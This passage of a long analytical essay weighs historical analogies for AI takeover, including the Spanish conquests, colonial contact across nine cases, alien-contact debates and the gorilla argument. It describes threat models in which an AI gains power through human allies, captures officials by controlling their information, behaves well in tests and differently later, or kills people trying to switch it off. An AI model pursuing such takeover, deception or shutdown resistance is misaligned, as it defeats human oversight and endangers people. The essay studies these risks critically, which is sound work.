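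The dates partly support him. McCaa (1995), in *Spanish and Nahuatl Views on Smallpox and Demographic Catastrophe*, traces the first epidemic in central Mexico to Narváez's fleet, which landed in April or May 1520. The disease reached Tenochtitlan in September or October. So Cortés had no help from smallpox when he won over Tlaxcala, entered the capital and seized the emperor. But the Aztecs drove him out before the epidemic reached them, and he took the city only afterwards.

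In *Predictions questions about conquistadors*, Kokotajlo recorded predictions before doing the reading and scored them later. He judged that without the disease, Cortés would definitely have had more than a 10 percent chance of winning, and possibly more than 50 percent. Nobody can check these estimates, and even if they are right, Cortés could still have been more likely to lose than to win.

Both sides of the argument about nine-tenths used the wrong number, because that figure covers the whole population collapse, much of which came after the conquest. *Megadrought and Megadeath in 16th Century Mexico* (Acuna-Soto, Stahle and colleagues, 2002) estimates that the first epidemic killed 5 to 8 million people and the epidemics beginning in 1545 and 1576 killed another 7 to 17 million. McCaa thinks smallpox was several times deadlier in the 1520 outbreak than in Europe, but he rejects the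 old claim that the outbreak killed half the population.

Who died of the disease, and when, mattered more. Cuitlahuac, the ruler who had driven the Spaniards out, died of smallpox after eighty days on the throne. New Aztec rulers normally established their authority by raiding subject towns. His young successor, Cuauhtémoc, had no chance to do this, and Cortés brought the towns over to his side one by one, often through diplomacy. Smallpox also killed Maxixcatzin, the Tlaxcalan leader who had persuaded his people to stand by Cortés after the retreat, but by then their loyalty was secure. When allied chiefs died, Cortés appointed their replacements. Kokotajlo is right that the epidemic struck both sides, but the Spanish gained most of the political benefit.

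The role of European disease is less clear in Peru. Around 1527 the emperor Huayna Capac and his heir both died of disease, and the civil war followed. CIDRAP's *Telltale DNA* reports that geneticists have found smallpox DNA in two of thirteen people from an Inca-period cemetery in northern Chile, the first direct molecular evidence of the virus there in the early colonial era, but it is still uncertain whether smallpox killed the emperor. The InterAmerican Institute argues that his symptoms better fit bartonellosis, a disease spread by sand flies and then unknown to the Spanish. If so, Pizarro was lucky to arrive just after a war of succession, though such wars are common enough that this would only slightly weaken Kokotajlo's argument.

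He should have kept the caveat, at least for Mexico. *Emergence of epidemic diseases*, a scientific review, calls smallpox the pivotal factor in the fall of Tenochtitlan. According to the study guide SuperSummary, the historian Matthew Restall lists epidemic disease first among five factors that together explain the conquest. The caveat doesn't defeat the argument, since an AI might well arrive during a war, a pandemic or some other upheaval, but it does mean that Mexico can't serve as an example of a small force beating a healthy empire.

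### Whose conquest was it?

Many historians object to Kokotajlo's starting question of how a few Spaniards beat the armies of huge empires. In *Exorcising the Ghosts of Prescott from Conquest Historiography*, a review of eight recent books, Dyck (2024) complains that scholars have spent most of five centuries asking it. Dyck calls the question misleading because it repeats the conquistadors' own version of events, and gives William Prescott, who wrote in the 1840s, much of the blame for keeping that version alive.

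This is awkward for Kokotajlo, because Prescott's history was one of the books that persuaded him to drop his caveat. A reader warned him that Prescott was out of date and recommended Restall. Kokotajlo replied that the modern books looked, if anything, more tendentious than Prescott's, but that he would read them.

Carballo (2021) says in *Native conquistadors* that the conquest would have been impossible without native allies, and that none mattered more than the Tlaxcalans. They supplied tens of thousands of experienced warriors, knowledge of the terrain, food and a safe place to retreat to. According to Restall, in *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest*, native people saw the conquest as a civil war in which the Spaniards played an important but secondary part. This fits Kokotajlo's own figure that Spaniards made up only about 1 percent of the army that took Tenochtitlan.

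By the final assault on Tenochtitlan, Cortés's coalition was roughly as large as the army defending the city. He needed strength comparable to his enemy's, but he could get it from allies who had their own reasons to fight. Mexico is therefore a counterexample only to the claim that a conqueror must own that strength or bring it with him.

Kokotajlo would accept most of this. In his talk he describes military takeover as a diplomatic process of getting people to obey you. The conqueror beats rivals one at a time, and each victory attracts allies for the next battle. It also helps to be a "Schelling point", an option that people settle on because they expect everybody else to. In the discussion afterward, somebody compared conquerors to billionaires, who are good enough to stay on top of something that keeps growing but are not a million times cleverer or luckier than other people. On this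 model, the size of a conquest depends more on how much there is to conquer than on how large the conqueror's advantage is, and Kokotajlo agreed.

The allies acted reasonably, given the empires they knew. Carballo explains that a Mesoamerican empire typically taxed the cities it defeated and left their politics, religion and economies alone. The Tlaxcalans expected the Spaniards to do much the same, but Spain was beginning to build an empire that ruled directly. Tlaxcala negotiated some autonomy for the rest of the century, but it did not get the outcome it had fought for.

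Restall also attacks what he calls the myth of completion, the idea that Spain controlled the Americas once the capitals fell. In Guatemala, as Dyck recounts, the Kaqchikel Maya first fought alongside the Spaniards and then rose against them twice. The last independent Maya kingdom did not fall until 1697. Kokotajlo has a good answer to this. His argument depends on when the invaded lose their last realistic chance of throwing the invaders out, even if the worst consequences take another century to arrive. Similarly, people might keep most of their institutions for years after it had become too late to remove machines from power.

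Restall's doubts about Moctezuma's captivity are more damaging to Kokotajlo's argument. Kokotajlo's main evidence that Cortés had already succeeded once before smallpox arrived is the story that the Spaniards ruled an empire through its captive emperor. That story goes back to letters in which Cortés was trying to justify himself to the king. A reviewer of Restall's later book on Cortés, writing for the history site Not Even Past, asks what about 250 badly injured and poorly supplied men could have hoped to achieve in Tenochtitlan. If Cortés was exaggerating, he had gained little more than allies and entry to the city without the help of smallpox.

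The objections about disease and about steel weapons against stone ones don't apply to Albuquerque's campaign, but he conquered much less. The political scientist J. C. Sharman argues that Europeans had no general military superiority in this period. According to London Review Bookshop's summary of his book *Empires of the Weak*, they deferred to strong Asian and African states and gained control of the sea largely because those states cared little about it. New York Journal of Books' review adds that the Europeans came in small bands that depended on local allies.

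Kokotajlo can fairly reply that Malacca was a city-state with far more people and soldiers than Albuquerque had. But the great land empires of Asia continued much as before. A machine might meet as little resistance as the Portuguese did if it sought only a few ports, but if it sought control of the world, it would be competing for things its opponents care about a great deal.

### The ventures that failed

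Kokotajlo denies that he picked his cases to suit the argument. He says that three such conquerors from one small corner of Europe, in one generation, can't be a coincidence, and that the conquistadors did not have many failures for every success. The Aztec and Inca empires were the two largest in the Americas, and both fell. He also says he had never heard of Albuquerque until the morning he started writing. He predicted that a third case would exist, searched, and found one. This is better than choosing three favourites, but a search for successful conquerors still leaves out those who failed.

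When someone at his talk asked about failed expeditions, Kokotajlo guessed that half a dozen to a dozen parties had wandered around the Americas, found little and starved. Narváez's expedition to Florida fits that description quite well. He landed there eight years after losing to Cortés and marched inland with about 300 men, of whom four eventually reached Mexico.

It doesn't describe Hernando de Soto, who had grown rich serving with Pizarro in Peru. In 1539 he landed in Florida with more than 600 men and about 200 horses. He had several times Pizarro's numbers, similar weapons and first-hand experience of toppling an empire, and he too took local rulers hostage. The large, well-organised chiefdoms he found there fought him. He died by the Mississippi in 1542, having conquered nothing, and about half of his men survived the expedition. His failure suggests that a modest edge plus experience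 is not enough for conquest.

The Mapuche of southern Chile resisted even more successfully. In 1553 they killed the Spanish governor, Pedro de Valdivia. Their leader, Lautaro, had been Valdivia's servant and had learned how the Spaniards used their horses. In 1598 they killed another governor, and within a few years the Spaniards had lost all their towns south of the Biobío river. The Mapuche kept most of their territory until Chile's army finished occupying it in the 1880s.

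Other ventures failed for more ordinary reasons. Dyck describes how Pedro de Alvarado, one of Cortés's captains, set out in 1534 to take the northern part of the Inca empire. He lost many of his people in the snows of the Andes, then found that Pizarro's partner had arrived first. The Welsers, a German banking family, governed Venezuela from 1528 to 1556 but founded nothing that lasted.

So Kokotajlo's claim that failures were few holds for large empires but not for the Americas as a whole. Much of the difference is probably due to how the victims organised themselves. An empire has a capital to seize, a ruler whose orders people obey, and resentful subjects who will join an invader. The Mapuche had no king to capture, and a treaty with one group did not bind the others.

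It is unclear which of these the modern world resembles. It has about two hundred governments and no emperor, which should help the defenders. But nearly all of those governments depend on the same few kinds of computer systems, while the Mapuche depended on nothing comparable that the Spaniards could capture.

### Allies, hostages and experience in the AI case

Kokotajlo imagines some humans, advised by AI, defeating other humans, rather than a war between humans and robots. By the end the AI advisers have become the real rulers, and the people who obey them suppress the people who don't. The people who obey correspond to the Tlaxcalans. A government or company might work with a powerful AI to get ahead of a rival, expecting to be in charge afterwards, as the Tlaxcalans expected an ordinary change of empire.

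*Divide-and-Conquer Dynamics in AI-Driven Disempowerment* (2023) models when opposition to an AI industry that is replacing people splits in this way. It finds division more likely when members care too little about the future, underestimate the harm that defeat would bring, think defeat is inevitable, or don't notice how vulnerable they are. The Tlaxcalans' main mistake was underestimating the harm. They had no way to examine Spanish intentions. People can test their machines, but a machine might behave well in the tests and differently later.

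A hostage ruler is useful because people keep obeying him. Atahualpa's generals held back while he was alive, and the empire carried out his orders even though everyone knew the Spanish were holding him. An AI could gain similar power without kidnapping anyone. If an official relied on it for all information and approved whatever it recommended, its decisions would carry that official's authority. This could be harder to notice than a kidnapping, even for the official.

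At this point a coup may be a better comparison than an invasion. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) uses the Chilean coup of 11 September 1973, in which the armed forces overthrew President Salvador Allende and ended 46 years of democratic rule. It acknowledges that humans carried out the whole coup, but suggests that an autonomous AI might one day organise something similar remotely. Soldiers, unlike conquistadors, already have weapons and a trusted place in the state. An AI used throughout a government would start from a similar position and would not have to learn about the country as it went along.

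The comparison is weakest on experience. Kokotajlo argues that the conquistadors outwitted their victims because they had experience of conquest. Pizarro interviewed Cortés before setting out, the Spaniards had already conquered the Canary Islands, and the Portuguese had spent a century seizing ports around Africa. The Incas, by contrast, knew nothing of what had happened in Mexico. Kokotajlo admits that no AI would have experience of taking over the world, but suggests that greater intelligence might substitute for it. Perhaps it would, but the conquests aren't evidence for this, because the conquistadors were no more intelligent than the people they defeated.

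Defenders can gain experience too. Kokotajlo later gave the example of Japan, whose government the Dutch had warned before American warships arrived in 1853 to force the country open. Its leaders kept well away from the visitors, and Japan modernised and stayed independent. He offered this example tentatively, since Japan was also more united than the Inca empire and the Americans wanted less than Pizarro did. People facing a superintelligence might have a similar advantage if weaker AIs had already tried something similar and failed, and if people noticed in time to act.

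## How less technologically developed peoples fared after contact

The conquests of Mexico and Peru belong to a much longer history of unequal meetings, and many pessimists argue from the whole of it. Their argument doesn't depend on how a few hundred Spaniards won:

1. When societies with very unequal technology met, the weaker one usually suffered badly.
2. A superintelligence would stand to humanity as the stronger society stood to the weaker.
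3. So humanity should expect to suffer badly.

The analogy's opening premise is about history, so it is easier to check than most claims about the singularity. The comparison with superintelligence is vaguer than it looks, because the stronger societies had several advantages at once. Europeans reached the Americas with guns, ocean-going ships, horses and smallpox, and a machine might have equivalents of only some of these.

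### The argument about aliens

Writers applied this reasoning to visitors from space long before anyone applied it to computers. H. G. Wells opens *The War of the Worlds* (1898) by recalling that European settlers had wiped out the Tasmanians within fifty years, and asks whether people who had done this could complain if Martians treated them the same way.

Whether to contact extraterrestrials became a practical question in 1974, when astronomers in Puerto Rico beamed a message at a distant star cluster. Baum, Haqq-Misra and Domagal-Goldman (2011), in *Would Contact with Extraterrestrials Benefit or Harm Humanity?*, report that the Nobel laureate Martin Ryle opposed such messages because he feared an attack. The geographer Jared Diamond wrote in 1999 that aliens might "kill, infect, dissect, conquer, displace or enslave us", as people had done to unfamiliar humans and apes. Stephen Hawking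 used Columbus as the example in his own warning. The Space Review, recounting it, adds that native populations across the Americas fell by up to 90 percent.

Optimists answered that any civilisation able to reach us is probably far older than ours, and that a warlike one would have destroyed itself by now, so the survivors must be peaceful. Baum and colleagues add an ecological argument. They reason that a civilisation that grew exponentially would either have collapsed or have filled the galaxy already. Since nobody has seen one that fills the galaxy, any aliens we meet have probably learned to live sustainably and don't need our planet. But they make an exception for a civilisation that expands exactly as fast as its resources allow, which they think would probably consume the Earth and destroy anyone who got in its way.

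In a dialogue with fellow space writer Cooper, Gilster calls the idea that any civilisation that survives must be peaceful "facile at best". A civilisation could abolish war among its own members and still attack strangers. Wright and Oman-Reagan (2017), in *Visions of Human Futures in Space and SETI*, trace the belief that advanced societies are also enlightened back to nineteenth-century theories that ranked all peoples on a single scale, with Europeans at the top. Social scientists have since abandoned those theories.

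Even if the argument works for aliens, it doesn't apply to a newly built superintelligence, which would have no long record of survival from which to infer good behaviour.

Baum and colleagues sort the possible outcomes of contact with aliens into beneficial, neutral and harmful. Selfish aliens might enslave us or put us on display. "Universalist" aliens, who value all lives equally, might still destroy humanity if they could use its resources to support more lives. Aliens might also harm us by accident, such as by losing control of their own AI. The harmful scenarios outnumber the others, but Baum and colleagues warn that this doesn't make harm likely, and they give no probabilities. The same caution applies to long lists of AI disasters, because the length of a list depends mostly on how hard its writers tried to think of scenarios.

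The anthropologist Kathryn Denning thinks the whole debate rests on poor history. In *Ten Thousand Revolutions* (2006), she argues that most popular accounts of civilisation are too simplified to be accurate, and that scientists who search for aliens tend to reason from a single case where an anthropologist would compare many. Her examples of people who give such accounts include Diamond, a pessimist about contact, and Kurzweil, an optimist about the singularity. She considers Columbus a poor model for meeting aliens, partly because she thinks the Old World prevailed through extraordinary epidemics rather than a superior civilisation. Michael Michaud, a former American diplomat who wrote a book on contact, noticed that optimists and pessimists each choose the historical episodes that suit them.

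Charbonneau describes some astronomers as deeply critical of colleagues who likened the search for aliens to colonial exploration. Indigenous studies scholars whom a Berkeley search group consulted in 2018 complain in The Conversation's *First contact with aliens could end in colonization and genocide* that hardly anyone from the humanities or social sciences has had a say in preparing for contact. The psychologist Albert Harrison is less hostile to historical comparisons. In *Encountering extraterrestrial intelligence* (2015), he treats them as a source of promising ideas whose value depends on how closely the old case matches the new one.

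### Nine cases

One way to address Denning's complaint is to look at more cases, including some that don't fit the pattern. The table deliberately includes cases that vary in size, date and outcome, so the share of bad outcomes in it doesn't show how often contact ends badly. Most of the early population figures are rough.

| People | Contact | Population | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peoples of the Americas | From 1492 | About 60 million in 1492, about 6 million in 1600 | Lost almost everywhere, in some regions only in the nineteenth century |
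| Aboriginal Tasmanians | British settlement, 1803 | Perhaps 6,000 in 1803; 47 left in government custody in 1847 | Lost by the mid-1830s |
| Moriori of the Chatham Islands | Māori invasion, 1835 | About 1,700 in 1835, 101 in 1862 | Lost at once |
| Māori | Cook's visit, 1769 | About 100,000 in 1769, 42,000 in 1896 | Lost in stages after 1840 |
| Japanese | American warships, 1853 | About 35 million in 1872, 44 million in 1900 | Kept, under unequal treaties until 1911 |
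| Siamese (Thai) | British trade treaty, 1855 | No collapse; about 8 million in 1911 | Kept, with the loss of outlying lands |
| Ethiopians | Italian invasion, 1895–96 | No reliable count; severe famine from 1888 to 1892 | Kept in 1896, lost from 1936 to 1941 |
| Nahua of Peru | Loggers, 1984 | About half died within a few years | Live in a state reserve |
| Sentinelese of the Andaman Islands | Brief raids and visits since 1880 | Unknown, perhaps 50 to 200 | Kept, because India forbids landings |

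Nobody counted the people of the Americas in 1492, so Koch, Brierley and colleagues (2019) combined published regional estimates in *Earth system impacts of the European arrival and Great Dying* to reach the figures in the table. Their likely range for the starting population is about 45 to 78 million. They estimate that the deaths that followed European arrival reached 56 million by 1600, about a tenth of the world's population at the time, according to their summary for general readers, *European colonisation of the Americas killed 10% of world population*. Forest grew back over about 56 million hectares of abandoned farmland, an area roughly the size of France, and they think this regrowth helped to lower atmospheric carbon dioxide.

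Other scholars start from very different population totals for the hemisphere. The anthropologist Alfred Kroeber proposed 8.4 million in 1939, and Henry Dobyns proposed 90 to 112 million in 1966. A lower total means fewer deaths, but colonial tax and labour records show severe declines in many places whatever the total was.

Rising seas had cut Tasmania off from the Australian mainland about 10,000 years before the British came. The settlers wanted grazing land, and by 1830 they had about a million sheep on former Aboriginal hunting grounds. In the war that followed, Aboriginal fighters killed more than 200 colonists, and colonists probably killed at least 600 Aboriginal people. In 1830 the governor sent some 2,000 men across the settled districts in a line to drive out the survivors, but they caught only two. A lay preacher then persuaded most of the remaining Aboriginal people to move to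 a small island, where many died of chest infections. Newspapers announced the death of the "last" Tasmanian in 1876, and Wells believed them. The newspapers had ignored families of mixed descent on the islands of Bass Strait, and about 30,000 people in Tasmania now identify as Indigenous.

The Māori conquered the Moriori with only a modest advantage in technology. Both peoples descend from the same Polynesian settlers. In 1835 about 900 Māori, from two tribes that war had pushed out of their lands, sailed on a European ship to the Chatham Islands, 800 kilometres east of New Zealand. They had muskets, but the Moriori outnumbered them almost two to one. Moriori law forbade killing, and after a long council the Moriori decided to keep to it and offer to share the islands. The invaders killed about 300 of them and enslaved the rest. Optimists about aliens expect old civilisations to have lasted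 by giving up war. The Moriori had lasted for centuries that way, but it left them defenceless against the invaders.

The Māori were victims too. From 1818 northern tribes used newly bought muskets to raid neighbours who had none, and perhaps 20,000 people died before guns had spread to all the tribes. Māori engineers then adapted their hill forts to withstand artillery, and at Gate Pā in 1864 some 230 defenders repelled about 1,700 British troops. But the British Empire could keep sending soldiers and settlers. The army took some Māori land, and after the fighting the Māori lost much of the rest through the courts and land sales.

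Indigenous populations often recovered without regaining their independence. Nearly 900,000 people in New Zealand now identify as Māori, but Māori land makes up about 5 percent of the country. In Mexico's 2020 census, 23 million people considered themselves Indigenous, more than most estimates of the population when Cortés arrived. Part of the growth comes from changes in how people describe themselves, but much of it is an actual increase in population.

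These peoples' recovery is evidence against the view that unequal contact normally ends in extinction, but it relied on things that people and machines don't share. Survivors passed on some resistance to the new diseases. They married newcomers, learned their trades and voted in their elections, and they could demand fair treatment as fellow human beings. People being displaced by machines could do few of these things.

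These cases mostly support the historical premise if suffering badly includes losing control of one's own affairs. Even Japan had to sign treaties it hated. If suffering badly means mass death, the premise has important exceptions. Outsiders first met the roughly one million people of the New Guinea highlands in the 1930s, and contact there was disruptive but much less deadly, partly because of better medicine and administration. The cases also provide less evidence than the same number of independent cases would, because most of the stronger parties were a few European states expanding in the same few centuries, with similar aims and the same germs.

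### What did the harm

Disease was probably the biggest killer in the Americas, and it usually spread unintentionally, as when a sick passenger brought smallpox. Machines don't carry germs, and although someone could use AI to make a pathogen, they would need a motive to do it. The 90 percent figure therefore doesn't carry over to superintelligence.

Disease was rarely the only cause of death, though. Smallpox first reached the Caribbean island of Hispaniola at the end of 1518. In 1514, Spanish officials had counted only about 26,000 of the island's native Taíno, down from at least 200,000 in 1492 by even cautious estimates. The historian Andrés Reséndez blames slavery and overwork in the gold mines for most of that early loss. Other infections may have contributed, but hungry, exhausted people also die of illnesses they would otherwise survive.

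In the late 1880s the Italians on the Red Sea coast accidentally introduced rinderpest, a virus that doesn't affect humans, by importing infected cattle. It killed most of Ethiopia's cattle, including the oxen that farmers needed for ploughing, and perhaps a third of Ethiopia's people died in the resulting famine. A machine pursuing an unrelated aim could do similar damage without attacking anybody, by destroying something that people depend on.

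How native peoples fared depended heavily on whether colonists wanted their land, their labour or both. The historian Patrick Wolfe argued that settler colonies need territory more than they need native workers, so they tend to remove the people. The Spaniards in Peru wanted miners and taxpayers. They treated the native people atrociously but had a reason to keep some alive, and the Crown issued laws to limit the abuse, though its officials often ignored them. Baum and colleagues report a suggestion by the astronomers Iosif Shklovskii and Carl Sagan that interstellar travellers would hardly need human slaves, because they would have machines to do the work. A superintelligence with capable robots would have little need for human slaves either. That makes enslavement less likely, but it also removes one of the reasons conquerors had for keeping people alive.

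Most deliberate killing was a means to some other end, such as clearing pasture, punishing resistance or frightening a population into obedience. Contempt for the victims made killing easier, but settlers rarely came in order to kill. A machine that felt no contempt for people could still have similar reasons to kill them if they held something it wanted or were trying to switch it off.

Of the harms that followed contact, the loss of institutions is the closest parallel to what machines might do, because it requires neither germs nor violence. In New Zealand, the Native Land Court, set up in 1865, turned land that tribes had held in common into titles that named individuals could sell. Debts and legal costs then led to many of the sales. Many Māori took part willingly at each step, under rules others had written. People who hand their economies and legal systems to machines could lose control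 in much the same way, as the theory of gradual disempowerment predicts. Baum and colleagues write that contact with aliens might demoralise humanity even if the aliens were friendly and left people free to refuse their knowledge. Such a collapse would be harder to blame on anyone, and perhaps harder to stop.

The Sentinelese are safe from most of these harms because a stronger society has decided to leave them alone. A British officer kidnapped six of them around 1880. The two adults soon died, and he sent the four children home with presents. India now bans boats from approaching the island, and it did not prosecute the islanders for killing an American missionary who landed illegally in 2018. Brazil has avoided forcing contact on isolated peoples since 1987. Optimists can fairly point out that these policies come from the stronger society's values, since India could easily occupy the island.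 But the policies came only after four centuries in which most isolated groups that outsiders reached lost heavily, and they are fragile. In 2025 the campaign group Survival International counted at least 196 uncontacted groups worldwide and warned that half could disappear within ten years, mainly because of logging, mining and other business.

### How some societies stayed independent

The people of Japan, Siam and Ethiopia had lived with smallpox and measles for centuries, so contact didn't cause mass deaths from disease. They also had central governments that could raise taxes, negotiate and buy weapons. During the Spanish conquests, such governments had been a weakness because the invaders could seize them, but in the nineteenth century they helped these countries defend themselves.

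Above all, the peoples who fared best acquired the stronger side's technology. Japan's new government, which took power in 1868, hired some 3,000 foreign experts, sent students abroad and copied whatever seemed to work, including the British navy and the German army. By 1905 Japan had defeated Russia. Japan's neighbours did not benefit, since it had by then taken Taiwan and was about to take Korea.

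Ethiopia couldn't build modern weapons, so it bought them. The emperor Menelik II acquired tens of thousands of rifles, many of them from Italy, which hoped to make him a client ruler. At Adwa in March 1896, his army of about 100,000 men defeated an Italian force of under 18,000. The victory kept Ethiopia independent for forty years.

Siam fought much less and conceded much more. It accepted a cap on its import taxes and gave up the right to try foreigners in its own courts. France took Laos from it in 1893, and it lost more territory in 1907 and 1909. Its kings reformed the army, the law and the administration with the help of foreign advisers. They also benefited from the rivalry between Britain and France, which agreed in 1896 to leave the centre of the country alone as a buffer between their colonies.

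Modernising was not enough by itself to keep a country independent. Hawaii had a written constitution, recognition from the great powers and one of the highest literacy rates in the world. But disease had cut its native population from several hundred thousand to about 40,000, and in 1893 foreign planters and businessmen overthrew the queen with the help of American marines. Ethiopia had defeated Italy once, but the technological gap widened again, and Italy conquered it after invading in 1935 with aircraft and mustard gas.

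These escapes are less encouraging for people facing a superintelligence than they seem. The Japanese were as intelligent as the Americans, and they could buy the knowledge and equipment they lacked. A Japanese engineer could study in Glasgow and come home able to do what a Scottish engineer did. If a machine's advantage were intelligence itself, people could not close the gap by studying, and the machine could keep improving while they learned.

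People might rely on AI systems they trust to protect them from ones they don't. This would be the closest equivalent to Menelik's rifles, except that the AI systems might have goals of their own. Rivalry among several machines could also help people, as rivalry between Britain and France helped Siam, unless the machines divided the territory among themselves, as European governments did with most of Africa.

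*What would power-seeking misaligned AGI actually do?* replies to the pessimists that when powerful agents with conflicting goals meet, they overwhelmingly settle into cooperation, avoidance or indifference. Japan and Siam broadly fit this description, but the claim depends almost entirely on both sides being powerful. Britain compromised with Siam because a war would have been expensive and might have drawn in France. It had no such reason to compromise with the Tasmanians. The reply is reassuring only if people stay strong enough that the machines would lose a lot by fighting them.

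### Did contact bring gains in the long run?

Someone could still argue that contact was eventually beneficial. The best-known evidence is *Colonialism and Modern Income* (2009), in which the economists James Feyrer and Bruce Sacerdote compared about eighty islands and found that those that had spent longer as European colonies are richer today. Each extra century as a colony was associated with about 40 percent higher income per head and with lower infant mortality. The association was stronger for colonial years after 1700 than for earlier ones.

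Simply comparing how long islands were colonies with their modern incomes could mislead, since Europeans may have settled the most promising islands first. In the age of sail, however, prevailing winds made some islands easy to reach and others hard, for reasons unrelated to their economic prospects. Feyrer and Sacerdote therefore estimated how long each island would have been a colony based on wind alone, and found that this estimate predicted modern income.

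The method works only if wind affected today's income solely through colonisation. That assumption is open to doubt because wind also shaped later shipping routes and local climate. Nearly every island in the sample became a colony at some point, so the study compares longer with shorter colonial rule and can't show how an island would have done with trade and no colonisers. Some of the richer islands also still belong to wealthy countries and receive money from them.

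A more basic limit is that an island's income today is the income of its current inhabitants. In much of the Caribbean, Europeans largely destroyed the original population and brought in enslaved Africans, whose descendants make up most of today's inhabitants. Their income is little evidence of how the Taíno fared under colonisation. Tasmania would still be prosperous if no Aboriginal Tasmanians had survived. Similarly, an economy run by superintelligent machines could be a thousand times the size of ours without any humans in it.

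The descendants of colonised peoples often live much better than their ancestors in some respects. Māori life expectancy is now more than seventy years, perhaps twice what it was in 1769. But most of this gain came from modern medicine, which Japan got without becoming a colony.

### "Guns against sticks"

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy applies the argument to AI most bluntly, describing a contest between people and superintelligence as sticks against guns. In the interview *These are the only 5 jobs that will remain in 2030*, he also borrows from the older debate about aliens, saying that anyone who learned they would land in three years would be panicking. On the podcast Clearer Thinking, host Spencer Greenberg similarly says that a side with swords will always lose to a side with guns.

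Greenberg's "always" is too strong for a single battle. At Isandlwana in 1879, a Zulu army that fought mainly with spears killed about 1,300 of the 1,800 or so men in a British camp. But Britain sent more troops and won the war within six months, so Greenberg is closer to the truth about wars. The Zulus could see what a rifle did and count the men who carried them, but Yampolskiy doubts that people would know even that much about the machines they faced. In an interview with Triggernometry (2026), he compares humans to squirrels, which don't know what a gun or a trap is and so couldn't guess how people might kill them.

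Critics of the analogy with colonization reply that colonists were violent because they competed with native people for land and food, whereas an AI doesn't eat and has no use for farmland. They add that an AI has no aims of its own and produces nothing until somebody gives it an instruction, so the real danger is human carelessness. One critic instead compares AI to drug-resistant bacteria, which people bred by accident by overusing antibiotics.

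The point about instructions is weak. Developers already give AI agents a single instruction and leave them to work for hours, choosing their own steps. A Spanish captain also acted on orders from home, but once he was in Peru, the king had very little control over how he carried them out.

The settlers in Tasmania wanted land because they needed grass for sheep, whose wool they sold to English mills. Pessimists argue that a superintelligence would likewise seek energy, raw materials and room for computers as a means to other goals, a tendency called instrumental convergence. Yampolskiy suggests that it might cool the whole planet because computers run more efficiently in the cold, or turn the planet into fuel for a journey to another galaxy. He admits that these examples are hypothetical and unsupported. He claims that a machine could kill everyone without hating anyone, simply because nobody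 had managed to make it care about people.

This answers the objection about hunger but doesn't show that a superintelligence would take everything within reach, so Thorstad's criticism still applies. Fifteenth-century China is an example of a stronger society that held back. Between 1405 and 1433 the Chinese admiral Zheng He led seven expeditions across the Indian Ocean, the largest with about 27,000 men, when few of the ports he visited could have resisted him. He fought occasionally and demanded respect and tribute for his emperor, but he founded no settler colonies. The government eventually ended the voyages, partly because they cost too much.

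Pessimists can accept this example and still worry, because the next power may not show the same restraint. If several developers build superintelligences, most of the machines might not try to take more than they have, but one that did would still endanger people unless the others stopped it. China's restraint gave the ports around the Indian Ocean no lasting protection. The Portuguese, who intended to stay, arrived in 1498, sixty-five years after the last Chinese voyage.

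## How humans treat other animals

Human treatment of other animals comes closer to showing what happens when one side simply thinks better than the other, which meetings between human societies can't show. Gorillas are far stronger than people but survive only where people leave them some forest. Many pessimists conclude that a more intelligent species would decide our fate in the same way.

### The gorilla problem

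The computer scientist Stuart Russell calls this the gorilla problem. In *Should We Fear Supersmart Robots?* (Scientific American, 2016), he wrote that if gorillas had accidentally created humans, they would probably now wish they hadn't. The human line actually arose from the ancestors of gorillas by pure chance about 10 million years ago, according to Taipei Times (2024).

Russell (2022), in *If We Succeed*, reduces the argument to two premises: intelligence gives people power over the world and over other species, and people will build systems with superhuman intelligence. People will then have to keep power, forever, over systems far more powerful than themselves. Russell does not predict that they will fail. His solution is a machine that aims at whatever people want but is unsure what that is. Such a machine would let people switch it off, because an attempt to do so is a sign that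 it is about to do something they don't want.

The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith, in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), examines a chimpanzee version of the analogy, which some writers call the second-species argument. The argument is that humans control what happens to chimpanzees mainly because humans are more intelligent. Chimpanzees should therefore have been careful about building humans, if they had been given the choice, and people should be equally careful about building agents more intelligent than themselves. Carlsmith calls this "suggestive, but far from airtight".

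He points out that chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but never controlled the fate of mice, so greater intelligence alone does not give one species control over another. People also have limited control over other animals and struggle, for example, to rid cities of rats. Intelligence may not be the best explanation for the control people do have, since a single human with no education or help would probably do worse than a chimpanzee in many environments. People dominate the planet largely because they work in groups and inherit what earlier generations learned.

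These points change the explanation more than the conclusion. If shared knowledge is what counts, machines have an advantage, because they start with much of what people have written down and developers can copy what one machine learns into thousands of others.

Carlsmith's most important qualification is that chimpanzees did nothing to steer the process that produced humans, whereas people control much of the process that produces AI. They may not control it well enough, however, and he thinks some of the worry remains. A machine with bad goals might try to spread, whereas nuclear contamination is only hard to clean up. He put the chance of an existential catastrophe of this kind by 2070 at about 5 percent, and a year later raised it to more than 10 percent. Those estimates rest on a separate six-step argument and don't depend on the comparison with chimpanzees.

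### One source case, every outcome

If a superintelligence gained as much control over people as people have over animals, human behaviour would not be a clear guide to what it would do next. People treat even a single species in different ways. They keep rabbits as pets, eat them, wear their fur and test chemicals on them. In 1950 Australian scientists released a virus to kill as many wild rabbits as possible.

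The table compares the main groups of mammals by weight. The weights come from the biologist Ron Milo and his colleagues, who estimated in 2023 that humans weigh about 390 million tonnes in total. The slaughter figures come from *Speciesism in AI*, a 2025 study of language models by Jotautaitė, Caviola and colleagues.

| Animals | Rough scale | Usual treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Farmed mammals | 630 million tonnes | People breed, confine and eat them |
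| Farmed land animals, including poultry | Over 70 billion slaughtered a year | The same, mostly in factory farms |
| Farmed fish | Over 100 billion killed a year | Few laws cover how they live or die |
| Dogs | 20 million tonnes | Some live as pets, but most roam around towns and villages |
| Wild land mammals | 20 million tonnes | People hunt some, protect some and take land from most |
| Wild sea mammals | 40 million tonnes | Whalers killed most of the large whales, which most countries now protect |
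| Managed honeybees | About 100 million hives | Beekeepers house them and treat their diseases |
| Mountain gorillas | About 1,000 animals | Rangers and vets guard them |

The table omits the worst outcome, extinction, because extinct species have no living animals to weigh. Over roughly the last 50,000 years, Australia lost nearly nine-tenths of its genera of large mammals, the Americas lost around three-quarters, and Africa lost about a fifth. Most of the losses outside Africa followed the arrival of modern humans, but the climate was also changing, and researchers still argue about how much it contributed. The human role is clearer in New Zealand. People first settled there around 1300, and within about two centuries all nine species of moa, a group of giant flightless birds, were extinct. The settlers hunted moa for food, and there is no reason to think they intended to wipe them out.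 In 2019 an intergovernmental panel on biodiversity estimated that about a million species of plants and animals now face extinction, mostly because of farming, fishing, logging and other activities that are not intended to cause it.

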